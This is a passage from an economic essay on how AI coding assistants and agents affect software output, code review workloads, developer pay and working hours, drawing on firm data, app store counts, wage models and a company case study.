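They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort at the next, which is much closer to coffee and cups. If the output of one stage is multiplied by A and nobody puts more effort into the next stage, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is their estimate of how heavily each stage relies on the one before it, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. By this formula, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 43%. Ten times as much raises it by 59%, and more code cannot raise it further because output is then limited by the effort available at the next stage.

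There are five such steps between lines of code and releases. Applying the formula five times to autocomplete's 228% increase in code gives a predicted 9% gain in releases, close to the 10% in the data. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, agents must also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues agree, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI does more of the later work.

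They chose the two parameters to fit five figures for autocomplete, and assumed that both are the same at every stage. They also hold human effort at each stage fixed, whereas a firm can tell people to write less and review more. The 0.25 describes how well a large amount of code can make up for missing work at later stages, not how easily a firm could replace its developers with AI.

### More apps but no more use

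If developers are releasing more software, some of it should show up in app stores. Demirer and colleagues count new arrivals in several of them. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Monthly new apps on Google Play rose from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000, after a long decline. Additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

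But people didn't use new apps any more than before. For each month's new apps, the researchers add up the downloads in the first three months, or the ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. These totals stayed flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The proportion of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the extra apps can't be helping people by suiting their tastes better, since hardly anybody uses them. That seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Each then has fewer users on average, as one would expect if people were moving to apps that suit them better.

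The flat totals suggest that the extra apps have not brought in many more users. The new apps may be worse, or people may have limited attention and need time to discover what is available. App stores also leave out software that firms sell to other firms or build for themselves.

### What happened inside firms

Chen and Stratton study software that employers pay people to write. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose product shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and tracks work from the first lines of code to the finished product.

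The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took some firms longer than others. Chen and Stratton compare firms that had adopted a tool with firms that had not yet adopted one or never did. This comparison works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. If firms adopted AI sooner because they were about to grow, the results would overstate its benefits.

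AI tools had little effect before agents. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work with Jira, a program in which teams list pieces of work as "issues" and mark them as resolved once the code is in use. After firms adopted agents, the number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The same was true of "epics", which are whole projects or features. A simple count would miss some of the gain if teams were taking on bigger issues, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign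 that issues had grown.

In November they revised the paper with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
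| Resolved issues | no significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper bound. Five more months with better agents may explain this, but the set of firms also changed. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

Chen and Stratton found no measurable change in employment in the August version of their paper. For agents, their data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total headcount, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its number of engineers. So by March 2026 agents had not caused large cuts across these firms, but smaller cuts in engineering, such as one developer in ten, could have gone undetected.

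### The queue for review

Suppose a team works 400 hours a week, and each pull request takes one developer six hours to write and a colleague two hours to review. The team completes 50 pull requests a week, spending 300 hours writing and 100 reviewing. Then coding agents halve the writing time.

If everyone still divides their time between writing and reviewing in the same way, the team writes 100 pull requests a week but reviews only 50, so it completes no more than before and the queue grows by 50 every week. Each pull request takes five hours to write and review, so if people shift enough time from writing to reviewing to keep up, the team completes 80 a week, a gain of 60%. But AI-written code may need more careful reading. If each review takes three hours rather than two, the team completes 67, a gain of a third, and spends half its time on review.

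Woodruff reports that at the firms in the Jellyfish data, the time between submitting a pull request and getting approval rose by 56.1% after they adopted agents. Code waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, the review took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Chen and Stratton had already found in August that more changes needed revision. In November they estimated that labour spent on coding had fallen by 22.7%, while labour spent on review had risen by 43.4%.

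Before agents were widespread, developers had already noticed their work shifting from writing code to checking it. In surveys that Vella and Blincoe ran in October 2024 and April 2025, 82% of software engineers who used AI said they spent less time writing code.

The extra reviewing seems to have kept quality up, at least at the firms Chen and Stratton study, where bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had argued that most teams would approve AI-written code without checking it properly, took this as evidence that he was wrong. He adds that firms that pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure how often a product breaks down.

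Data from two companies that sell tools to software teams look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. CircleCI, which runs automated tests and builds, analysed 28 million runs, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Total activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7%. Both companies have an interest in finding problems their products address, and neither comparison isolates the effect of AI as carefully as Chen and Stratton's.

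A firm can't easily fix the bottleneck by hiring reviewers, because a reviewer needs to know the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews in the Jellyfish data. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. In a simulation in the November version, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%, but a firm benefits from that increase only if the faster reviews still catch mistakes.

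### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates vary partly because newer tools have larger effects. Demirer and colleagues, who used the same method for each type of tool, find that supervised agents raised commits about three times as much as autocomplete did. The developers who took part in both of METR's trials were slower with AI at first, but within about a year they were probably faster with it.

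The evidence is mixed on whether the kind of task explains the differences between studies. AI may help most with small new programs, as in Peng's experiment, and least with large old ones that the developer knows well, as in the first METR trial. But the new recruits to METR's second trial worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, and their estimated speed-up was smaller than that of the returning developers. The two groups' intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

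It also matters whose output researchers measure. People who choose to adopt a tool probably expect to benefit from it, while a firm that adopts one has some employees who rarely use it. If half of a firm's developers use an agent and produce 40% more, the firm's output of code rises by only 20%. *Who is using AI to code?* (Science, 2026) looks beyond individual firms, at more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The gains seemed to go to senior developers, whereas Cui and colleagues found larger gains among the less experienced. Autocomplete may help beginners more, and other uses of AI may help experts more, but differences in method could also explain the conflicting results.

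Estimates also depend on how productivity is measured. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, with a typical study using about five. Results were more positive when researchers asked developers for their impressions than when they took objective measurements. O'Reilly notes that Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% productivity boost in a survey, while the company's pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. Neither figure measures how much more finished software the company produced.

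Peng's experiment and METR's trials timed developers, so they measure output per hour. The GitHub and Jellyfish results measure how much developers produced, regardless of how long they worked.

### What the employer has to share

The gain available to share depends on the extra value the employer receives, not the extra code. The ten-developer firm from the earlier example, with sales of $2.5 million and an AI bill of $100,000, needs 4% more saleable software to break even. Suppose its finished work rises by 13.7%, as in Chen and Stratton's November estimate, and customers buy all of it at the old price. Sales rise by $342,500, which leaves $242,500 after the AI bill, or $24,250 per developer. If the owners or the developers assumed that sales would grow as fast as pull requests, by 35.7%, they would expect to have $792,500 to divide. Developers who are told to double their pull requests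 could do so while producing hardly any more software to sell.

Even finished work is only a rough guide to value. A firm that sells subscriptions earns nothing from a new feature unless it attracts customers, keeps them from leaving or lets the firm charge more. Some valuable work adds little to a count of finished work, such as a repair that prevents a long outage or an internal tool that saves the sales staff an hour a day. Chen and Stratton count resolved issues and Demirer and colleagues count releases, and neither count measures what customers paid. A firm that resolves 13.7% more issues could therefore have a gain to share worth much less than 13.7% of its sales, or much more if resolving one of those issues wins it a large customer.

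## When does higher output per developer raise pay?

In the simplest economic theory of pay, firms compete for workers, and each firm keeps hiring until one more hour of work brings in no more than it costs. The hourly wage is then

wage = price of output × marginal product

where the marginal product is the extra output from one more hour. If a feature takes a developer 40 hours, and the least valuable feature that firms bother to build brings in $3,000, an hour of development is worth $75. Over a 2,000-hour year that comes to $150,000.

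A coding assistant raises a developer's marginal product, so pay should rise unless the price of the output falls. Most features aren't sold separately, so the price here is whatever one more feature adds to a firm's revenue or saves in costs.

The rule gives a market wage, not a reward for one person's output. A developer who is faster than others can negotiate higher pay because a replacement would produce less. If the extra speed comes from a coding assistant, the developer doesn't have that leverage, because a replacement would use the same assistant.

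Some developers finish two or three times as much work with coding agents but earn the same as before, and they expect the gap between productivity and pay to keep growing. They argue that developers earned well because software was hard to automate, outsource or learn to write, and that AI weakens all three protections. In their view, the price of programming falls because more people can write code and each can write more of it. They also tend to assume that developers' pay had kept up with productivity until now, which is doubtful because pay grew slowly in the Brookings figures while information technology became much cheaper.

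### Why the least valuable feature matters

Pay can fall even if nobody new learns to code, because firms build their most valuable features first. Suppose a small firm employs one developer for 160 hours a month at $75 an hour. Each feature takes 40 hours, so it costs $3,000 in wages. The four best ideas are worth $9,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000, so the fourth only just covers its cost.

With an assistant that raises output per hour by 25%, each feature takes 32 hours, and the developer has time for a fifth, worth $2,000. This raises the value of the month's work from $22,000 to $24,000. But the fifth feature costs $2,400 in wages, so the firm would rather stop at four and pay for 128 hours. If most firms are in this position, they will want fewer hours of development than developers offer, and pay will fall until the fifth feature is worth building, at $62.50 an hour. Developers would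 then earn 17% less while producing more value in total.

Pay would have risen if the fifth feature had been worth more than $2,400, or 80% of the fourth feature's value. So the effect on pay depends on how quickly firms use up their good ideas. Over time, firms think of new features, and cheaper development attracts customers who could not afford custom software before. Pay could therefore fall in the first year or two and recover later.

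### A 25% gain with the same number of developers

The same reasoning works for the whole software market. Suppose every developer gets the assistant, and the number of developers and their hours stay the same, so the supply of software rises by 25%. How far the price must fall to sell it all depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, the price changes by a factor of 1.25^(−1/e). Each developer produces 1.25 times as much, so pay changes by a factor of

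1.25 × 1.25^(−1/e) = 1.25^(1 − 1/e)

| Elasticity of demand | Change in the price of software | Change in pay | A $150,000 salary becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −36% | −20% | $120,000 |
| 1 | −20% | none | $150,000 |
| 2 | −11% | +12% | $167,700 |
| 4 | −5% | +18% | $177,300 |

Pay rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning customers spend more on software in total when it gets cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about AI in general: higher productivity can raise wages or employment if demand for the output grows at least as much as productivity, and may reduce them if it does not. Even with an elasticity of 4, pay rises by less than productivity, and customers get the rest of the gain through lower prices.

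The relevant elasticity is that of demand for software as a whole. A single firm that cuts its price can win many customers from its rivals, so demand for its own product may look very elastic. But if the rivals have the same assistant and cut their prices too, the firms are mostly taking customers from one another.

The example leaves out the cost of the assistant. If a firm spends $10,000 a year on AI for each developer, the amount it can pay each of them falls by $10,000, and with an elasticity of 2 the raise shrinks from $17,700 to $7,700. A gain of 25% may also be too high. With the 13.7% rise in finished work that Chen and Stratton estimated, the raise before AI costs would be about $9,900, which the $10,000 spent on AI would cancel.

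### When more people can write software

If AI also lets more people do the job, the price has to fall further. Multiplying the number of developers by n multiplies pay by n^(−1/e), provided the newcomers produce as much as everybody else. With an elasticity of 2, 10% more developers would cut the raise in the table from 12% to 7%, and 25% more would eliminate it. With an elasticity of 1, 10% more developers would make pay fall by 9% instead of staying the same.

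Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that whether AI opens a job to more people depends on which parts of the job it takes over. They compare two occupations that both lost routine work to computers over about four decades. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, and left clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, computers took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, and left the counting and stocking. Many more people could then do the job, and employment rose by 175% while wages fell by 13%. In another example, which Thompson gave MIT Sloan, satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets much less valuable, so there are now many more drivers, on lower wages.

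Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They used the specialised vocabulary in each task's description to measure the expertise it needs. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference between occupations, its wages rose by 18%. This held whether the occupation had gained or lost tasks overall.

Autor and Thompson expect coding assistants to raise pay for senior engineers and lower it for junior developers. Senior engineers hand over boilerplate and routine debugging, which were never why firms hired them, and spend more time on design. Junior developers' main skill was writing working code, which the assistant now does faster and more cheaply. Autor and Thompson therefore predict that entry-level wages will fall, but that more people may work in entry-level jobs, including some who know what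 they want to build but have little technical training.

If juniors' pay falls because the job has become easier to enter, their numbers should rise, but if pay and numbers fall together, firms want fewer juniors. The optimistic forecast for seniors depends on what the tools can do. Autor and Thompson give boilerplate, syntax and routine debugging as examples of what AI automates for seniors, but coding agents now attempt whole features. If agents became good at design, the forecast of lower pay for juniors would apply to seniors too.

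### When AI takes over tasks

In the elasticity example, the assistant makes people faster at everything they do. But automation in the strict sense means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the most widely used model of this.

Suppose making software takes ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of value added, and people do six of them and computers do four. The labour share is 60%. If coding agents take over one of the six, the labour share falls to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But the firm presumably switched because the agent was cheaper, and cheaper production lets it sell more, which creates more work in the five tasks people still do (the productivity effect).

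Total pay is value added times the labour share, so if the labour share drops from 60% to 50%, value added has to grow by 20% to keep total pay the same. If value added grows by only 10%, total pay falls by 8%. If it grows by 30%, total pay rises by 8%. This example assumes that each task keeps a fixed share of value, but in the full model automation lowers an industry's labour share however easily one task can substitute for another. The model does not determine whether total pay changes through wages or headcount.

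A later paper, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), finds that AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of income in a model of the whole economy. Wages fall only if AI is a closer substitute for labour than existing estimates suggest. Wages in a single occupation can still fall while wages across the economy rise.

New tasks can restore labour's share. If firms need people to audit agents' work, and this auditing replaces a task computers used to do, people again do six tasks out of ten and the labour share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and it always increases the demand for labour. They think it explains why wages grew quickly for so long despite so much automation. When American farms mechanised between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17%. But work moved into industry, where labour's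 share was already higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new kinds of job. But they estimate that over the three decades before 2017, automation displaced labour faster than before and new tasks appeared more slowly.

New tasks may also go to people other than the workers whose jobs were automated. Autor and Thompson calculate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, but they add that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers.

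AI Frontiers argues that workers have most to fear from machines that cost only slightly less than they do. The same is true in this model, because the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save little "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. Developers' high salaries should help here, since an agent that does $1,000 of a developer's work for $20 saves $980. But if a colleague then spends $600 worth of time reviewing the result, the saving falls to $380, and the agent becomes more like a so-so technology. The review queues at the firms Chen and Stratton studied suggest that this is a real possibility.

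The effect on pay therefore depends partly on whether a coding assistant automates tasks or makes people better at them. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that technology which makes labour more productive in all of its tasks raises demand for labour under plausible conditions and hardly changes labour's share of income. Autocomplete, which left the developer in charge of every line, was closer to this kind of technology, while agents that take a task from description to pull request are closer to automation.

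### Employers who can pay less than the work is worth

The analysis so far has assumed that competition forces firms to pay the full value of the marginal hour. In practice, employers can usually pay somewhat less, because changing jobs can mean a longer commute, different childcare or the loss of colleagues one likes. Economists call this power over pay monopsony power.

Suppose a firm has 100 developers on $150,000 each. The elasticity of labour supply to the firm, s, is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. If s is 4, the firm has to raise pay by 0.25%, or $375, to attract one more developer, and it has to give the same raise to the other 100. The newcomer costs $150,000 in salary plus $37,500 in raises for everyone else, so the firm will hire only if the newcomer brings in at least $187,500. Pay is therefore 80% of the value of the marginal developer's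 work. In general,

wage = MRP × s/(1 + s)

where MRP, the marginal revenue product, is the extra revenue from one more worker. With s = 2 the fraction would be 67%, and as s grows very large it approaches 100%, which is the competitive rule again.

Under the formula, developers can share in the gains from AI even when employers have this sort of power. If s stays at 4 and the marginal developer's work becomes 10% more valuable, rising to $206,250, pay also rises by 10%, to $165,000. When s is constant, employers' power lowers pay at every level of productivity, but pay still changes by the same percentage as productivity.

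Pay rises by less than the value of the work, or even falls, if employers gain power at the same time. If s drops from 4 to 3 while the work becomes 10% more valuable, pay rises by only 3%. If s drops to 2 instead, pay falls by 8%. AI could plausibly lower s, for instance if developers become afraid to leave a job because they doubt they'd find another.

Developers' pay also depends on what they could earn elsewhere. *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (Card, Cardoso and colleagues, 2016) models workers who have different tastes in workplaces and can fall back on an outside wage. The firm's best choice is to pay a weighted average of that wage and the worker's marginal revenue product. With parameters chosen to match the evidence, the outside wage gets about 93% of the weight. In this model, if one firm's developers become worth $20,000 a year more, their employer raises their pay by only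 about $1,500. If every employer's developers become worth $20,000 more and competition raises the outside wage by the same amount, pay rises by the full $20,000.

### How much of a firm's gain reaches its staff

In the monopsony model the employer simply announces a wage. Workers who are hard to replace can also bargain. Economists usually describe the result as

wage = outside wage + γ × surplus per worker

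The surplus is value added minus the cost of capital and what workers could earn elsewhere, and γ is the fraction of it that workers get.

Suppose the developers at the ten-developer firm from the earlier examples could earn $120,000 elsewhere. Value added is $250,000 per developer, so with no cost of capital the surplus is $130,000 each. Their pay of $150,000 gives them $30,000 of that surplus, or 23%. The assistant then raises value added by $52,500 per developer. If their bargaining position and outside wage stay the same, they also get 23% of the increase, a good raise of $12,100, but the labour share falls from 60% to 54%.

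Card and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that when value added per worker rises by 10% at one firm, wages there typically rise by 0.5% to 1.5%. The average in the newer studies, which track individual workers' wages, is 0.8%. At the ten-developer firm, where value added rises by 21%, a raise in line with that average would be about 1.5%, or $2,300 of the $52,500.

Kline, Petkova and colleagues, in *Who Profits from Patents?*, find that workers get a much larger share. They used American tax records to compare small firms whose first patent application the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose application it initially rejected. The two groups had been on similar paths before the decision. For patents in the most valuable fifth, initial approval raised the surplus (pay plus profit before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee a year. Workers'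 earnings rose by about $3,700, or 30 cents for each extra dollar of surplus.

Workers' shares varied widely around that average. People who already worked at the firm when it applied for the patent got about 61 cents per dollar, or about 48 cents excluding the inventors. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale. Starting pay for new hires did not change detectably.

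The patent study probably comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Most of the studies Card and colleagues reviewed follow ordinary fluctuations in productivity. Some of these are brief or are errors in the data, and employers have little reason to change salaries for those. When Kline and colleagues ignored the patent decisions and used ordinary fluctuations in their own data, their estimates shrank towards the usual range.

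But 30 cents seems optimistic for coding assistants. A patent stops rivals from copying the product, so the firm can keep its prices up for years. Anybody can subscribe to a coding assistant, and once rivals do, much of the gain may go to customers before staff can bargain over it. All of these studies also measure what happens when one firm does better than others, which makes them a reasonable guide to a firm that adopts agents early. They are a poor guide to what happens when the whole industry adopts agents, because what developers can earn elsewhere will then change too.

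Kline and colleagues' explanation for who gains is more likely to carry over. They estimate that replacing an established employee at these firms costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and they think firms share the gain to keep people who are expensive to replace. As long as review is the bottleneck, developers who already know the code have bargaining power. They would have much less if an agent could explain an unfamiliar codebase well enough for a newcomer to review changes safely.

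### Does technology or bargaining power decide the split?

*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) is a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions. Bivens and Zipperer argue that technology has little to do with how workers and owners divide the gains. They blame weak American wage growth since 1979 on the decline of unions, a minimum wage that lost value and long periods of high unemployment. They think the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position.

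Bivens and Zipperer disagree with the competitive account about how much freedom employers have in setting wages. In a competitive market, each level of employment goes with only one wage, so if pay lags behind productivity, something must have changed supply or demand. If employers have power, many wages are compatible with the same level of employment, and unions, laws and customs can settle which one workers get. Bivens and Zipperer point out that large minimum wage increases often have no significant effect on employment, which is hard to explain if the market allows only one wage.

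Another argument is based on timing. When the internet spread in the late 1990s, productivity growth sped up, and most workers got good raises because unemployment was low. After the pandemic, a labour shortage raised the wages of young people without degrees, although some people predicted that automation would hurt low-paid workers. The extra pay that graduates earn, which economists had often attributed to computers, has barely changed since 2010.

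These episodes show that rapid technological change can coincide with good pay, but they don't show that bargaining power was the reason, because a competitive market would also raise wages when labour is scarce. Bivens and Zipperer also write mostly about typical American workers and technologies that predate coding agents. Developers have needed unions less than most workers because they could easily threaten to leave.

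The two accounts are partly compatible. Technology and demand determine what a developer's work is worth, and bargaining power determines how much of that value the developer gets. Suppose demand for software is inelastic, with an elasticity of 0.5, so that a 25% productivity gain makes the marginal developer's work worth 20% less. If employers had been paying 80% of the work's value, developers would need to get 100% just to keep their old salaries. Bargaining could prevent a pay cut, but there would be no room for a raise. If the elasticity were 2 instead, the work would become 12% more valuable, and developers could get a raise of up to 40% without costing more than their work brought in.

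Several kinds of evidence could show which account fits developers better:

- **Prices and profits.** If pay is flat because the price of software is falling, profit per developer should not rise much. If software prices hold up and profits grow while pay stays flat, employers or AI suppliers are keeping the gain.
- **Pay at individual firms.** In a competitive market, equally skilled people earn the same whether or not their own employer is doing well. The patent study contradicts this for established staff but not for new hires.
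- **Unions and laws.** One could compare firms that use the same assistants and sell similar products but differ in whether their staff have a union or can freely join a competitor. If pay rises more where workers have more power, and employment does not fall, Bivens and Zipperer are right about developers. If employment falls, pay was already close to what the work was worth.
- **Resignations.** If a firm's pay falls behind its rivals' and few developers leave, the firm has a lot of power over them.

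No single comparison would be decisive. A firm with high profits might have a better product, for example, and unions may form where there is more to share.

### When code no longer shows who is good

AI may also affect pay by making it harder for employers to judge skill. Suppose half of the applicants for junior jobs will produce work worth $180,000 a year and the other half will produce work worth $120,000. The employer sets a coding test that 90% of the strong applicants pass, but only 30% of the weak ones. Three-quarters of those who pass are strong, so competing employers would offer them $165,000. If AI raises the weak applicants' pass rate to 70%, only 56% of those who pass are strong, and the offer falls to about $154,000. Strong applicants who pass then earn about $11,000 less, even though their skill hasn't changed. People with a long record of finished projects are less affected,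 because employers don't have to rely on the test.

*Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) studies developers who contribute to American companies' open-source projects. It compares those whose programming languages AI handles well with other developers, before and after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022. Coding activity rose about 9% more among senior developers than among juniors, who instead started more original projects. New projects from all-junior teams with high exposure to AI were worth 14% more, judging by the company's share price on release.

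Ye argues that other employers can now learn less about a junior's ability from their code, so juniors turn to creative work that AI can't easily imitate. Job moves fit this explanation. Juniors with more exposure to AI became 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter. Those who had done innovative work tended to move up, while those who had mainly written code tended to move down. Neither pattern appeared among seniors or in moves within a company, where managers already know how good people are.

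Ye did not observe employers misjudging anybody, so the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Ye cites an experiment in which AI made evaluators 4% to 9% worse at recognising expertise, but the participants were writing business pitches, not software. The "juniors" are people with below-median time on GitHub, in a sample that averages more than seven years there, so many of them are well past their first job. Open-source work is public, so developers have more reason to show off in it than in private code for an employer. Recent graduates have even shorter records, so the loss of code as a signal could hurt them more than anyone in Ye's data.

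## What happens to workloads and hours when more output is expected of each developer?

A developer whose salary stays the same can still gain from a coding assistant by finishing the usual work sooner. This depends on how much output the employer expects from each person. If expected output rises as fast as output per hour, the developer has no more free time than before, and if it rises faster, the developer has to work longer hours.

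Working more can mean longer hours, denser hours with fewer pauses and more tasks at once, or more tiring work, if checking an agent's code takes more concentration than writing one's own. For developers, the evidence for longer hours is weak, and the evidence for denser hours is somewhat better. Many developers also find supervising agents draining, even though most say that agents have reduced their workload.

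### The ratchet effect

Suppose a developer earns $12,000 a month for 160 hours of work and completes 20 pull requests, which take eight hours each. An assistant then raises output per hour by 25%, so each pull request takes 6.4 hours. The table shows the effect of different targets if the salary stays the same and the developer works as long as the target requires.

| | Pull requests a month | Hours a month | Pay per pull request | Pay per hour |
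|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 160 | $600 | $75.00 |
| Assistant, same target | 20 | 128 | $600 | $93.75 |
| Assistant, target up 25% | 25 | 160 | $480 | $75.00 |
| Assistant, target up 50% | 30 | 192 | $400 | $62.50 |
| Assistant, target doubled | 40 | 256 | $300 | $46.88 |

With a target of 25 pull requests, the employer pays 20% less for each one, but the developer works the same hours for the same money and loses only the chance of a 32-hour week. With a target of 30, the developer works longer for the same money, so hourly pay falls by a sixth.

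Employers often base the next target on the last result, so if a developer completes 25 pull requests in May, the employer may expect 25 in June. This is called the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, define it for workers on performance pay, who hold back because they expect the firm to respond to higher output by demanding more or paying less. A salaried developer with a target has a similar reason to hold back.

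Suppose the employer offers a one-off bonus of $1,000 for beating the target. A developer who keeps quiet and delivers 20 pull requests a month saves 384 hours over a year. One who delivers 25 in the first month gets the bonus but saves no time, because the target then stays at 25. The bonus comes to $2.60 for each hour given up.

A permanent raise could leave both sides better off. If the employer paid an extra $2,400 a month, the developer would earn the old rate of $75 an hour for the 32 hours, and the employer would get five more pull requests for $480 each. But the developer has to trust the employer not to raise the target again a few months later.

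### Do workers hide their gains?

*Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2018) found strong experimental evidence that people paid by the piece for a real task produced less than they could when they thought high output would raise what was expected of them later. An earlier version of the paper, *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), notes that many anecdotes describe this in real workplaces but that it is hard to demonstrate. A researcher would need to know how much people could have produced, which they have reason to conceal.

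Charness and colleagues also found substantial holding back in their experiments, but it nearly disappeared when they introduced competition, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This makes sense because workers who show what they can do may attract a better offer when firms are competing for them, and may lose their jobs if they hold back when jobs are contested. Since other developers have the same assistants, competition for jobs is more likely than competition for workers to reveal hidden gains.

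Employers can also stop workers from holding back effort by committing not to keep the productivity gains for themselves. *When Piece Rates Work* describes how employers and workers in Lancashire cotton spinning negotiated lists of standard piece rates that gave workers a share of the gains from new techniques. Firms refrained from cutting the rates, workers kept up their effort, and community standards helped to enforce the bargain. Software developers rarely have a comparable arrangement.

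Some workers seem to keep the time AI saves them. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in all kinds of jobs in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But people who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure on the job, and suggest that fixed output quotas gave them little reason to produce more.

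The researchers did not ask whether anyone was hiding the gain from an employer. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. If they stayed at work as long as before, this accounts for less than half of the time they saved. More than a third of users said their output had fallen. Some of them may have misunderstood the question, which would push the correlation towards zero.

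Developers can easily hide the time they save by opening a pull request days after finishing the task, but an employer who knows they have coding assistants can raise their targets anyway. One software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said that managers now expected everything to take much less time, so "they're giving me more work to do in less time". A respondent to *The Fast and Spurious* (2026), Afroz, Feng and colleagues' survey of 415 software practitioners, also described a growing expectation to deliver more just because the tools exist.

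### A company that asked for twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses emailed its engineering staff a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The measure was the number of pull requests merged into the shared code per engineer per month. The company put no limit on developers' use of its two AI tools, Cursor and Claude Code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the results in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

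The company reached the target in the tenth month. Developers active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The announcement itself had little effect, as output barely changed around that date.

He and colleagues estimated how much of the rise came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then grew with use, to about 46% above its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and occurred among both users and non-users. Some of it may also be due to AI, for example through automated reviewers or tools that the company didn't log, so the researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between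 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

The lower figure is also uncertain, because two stricter methods give average gains from adoption of about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing, but the heaviest users may have used AI more because they had more work to do.

He and colleagues found no sign that developers had reached the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the proportion with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. However, agents may write longer code than people do, and the researchers had no record of what the extra pull requests achieved. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, finished work rose by much less than pull requests did.

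### Who reviews twice as much code?

Developers can end up with more work even if their employer raises targets only as much as coding speeds up. Suppose a developer spends 120 hours a month writing 20 pull requests and 40 hours reviewing 20 of a colleague's. Coding agents halve the time it takes to write one, so the employer doubles everybody's target. Writing 40 pull requests still takes 120 hours, but the developer now has 40 to review, which takes 80 hours. The total is 200 hours, or 50 a week. To get back to 40 hours a week, the developer would have to halve the time spent on each review.

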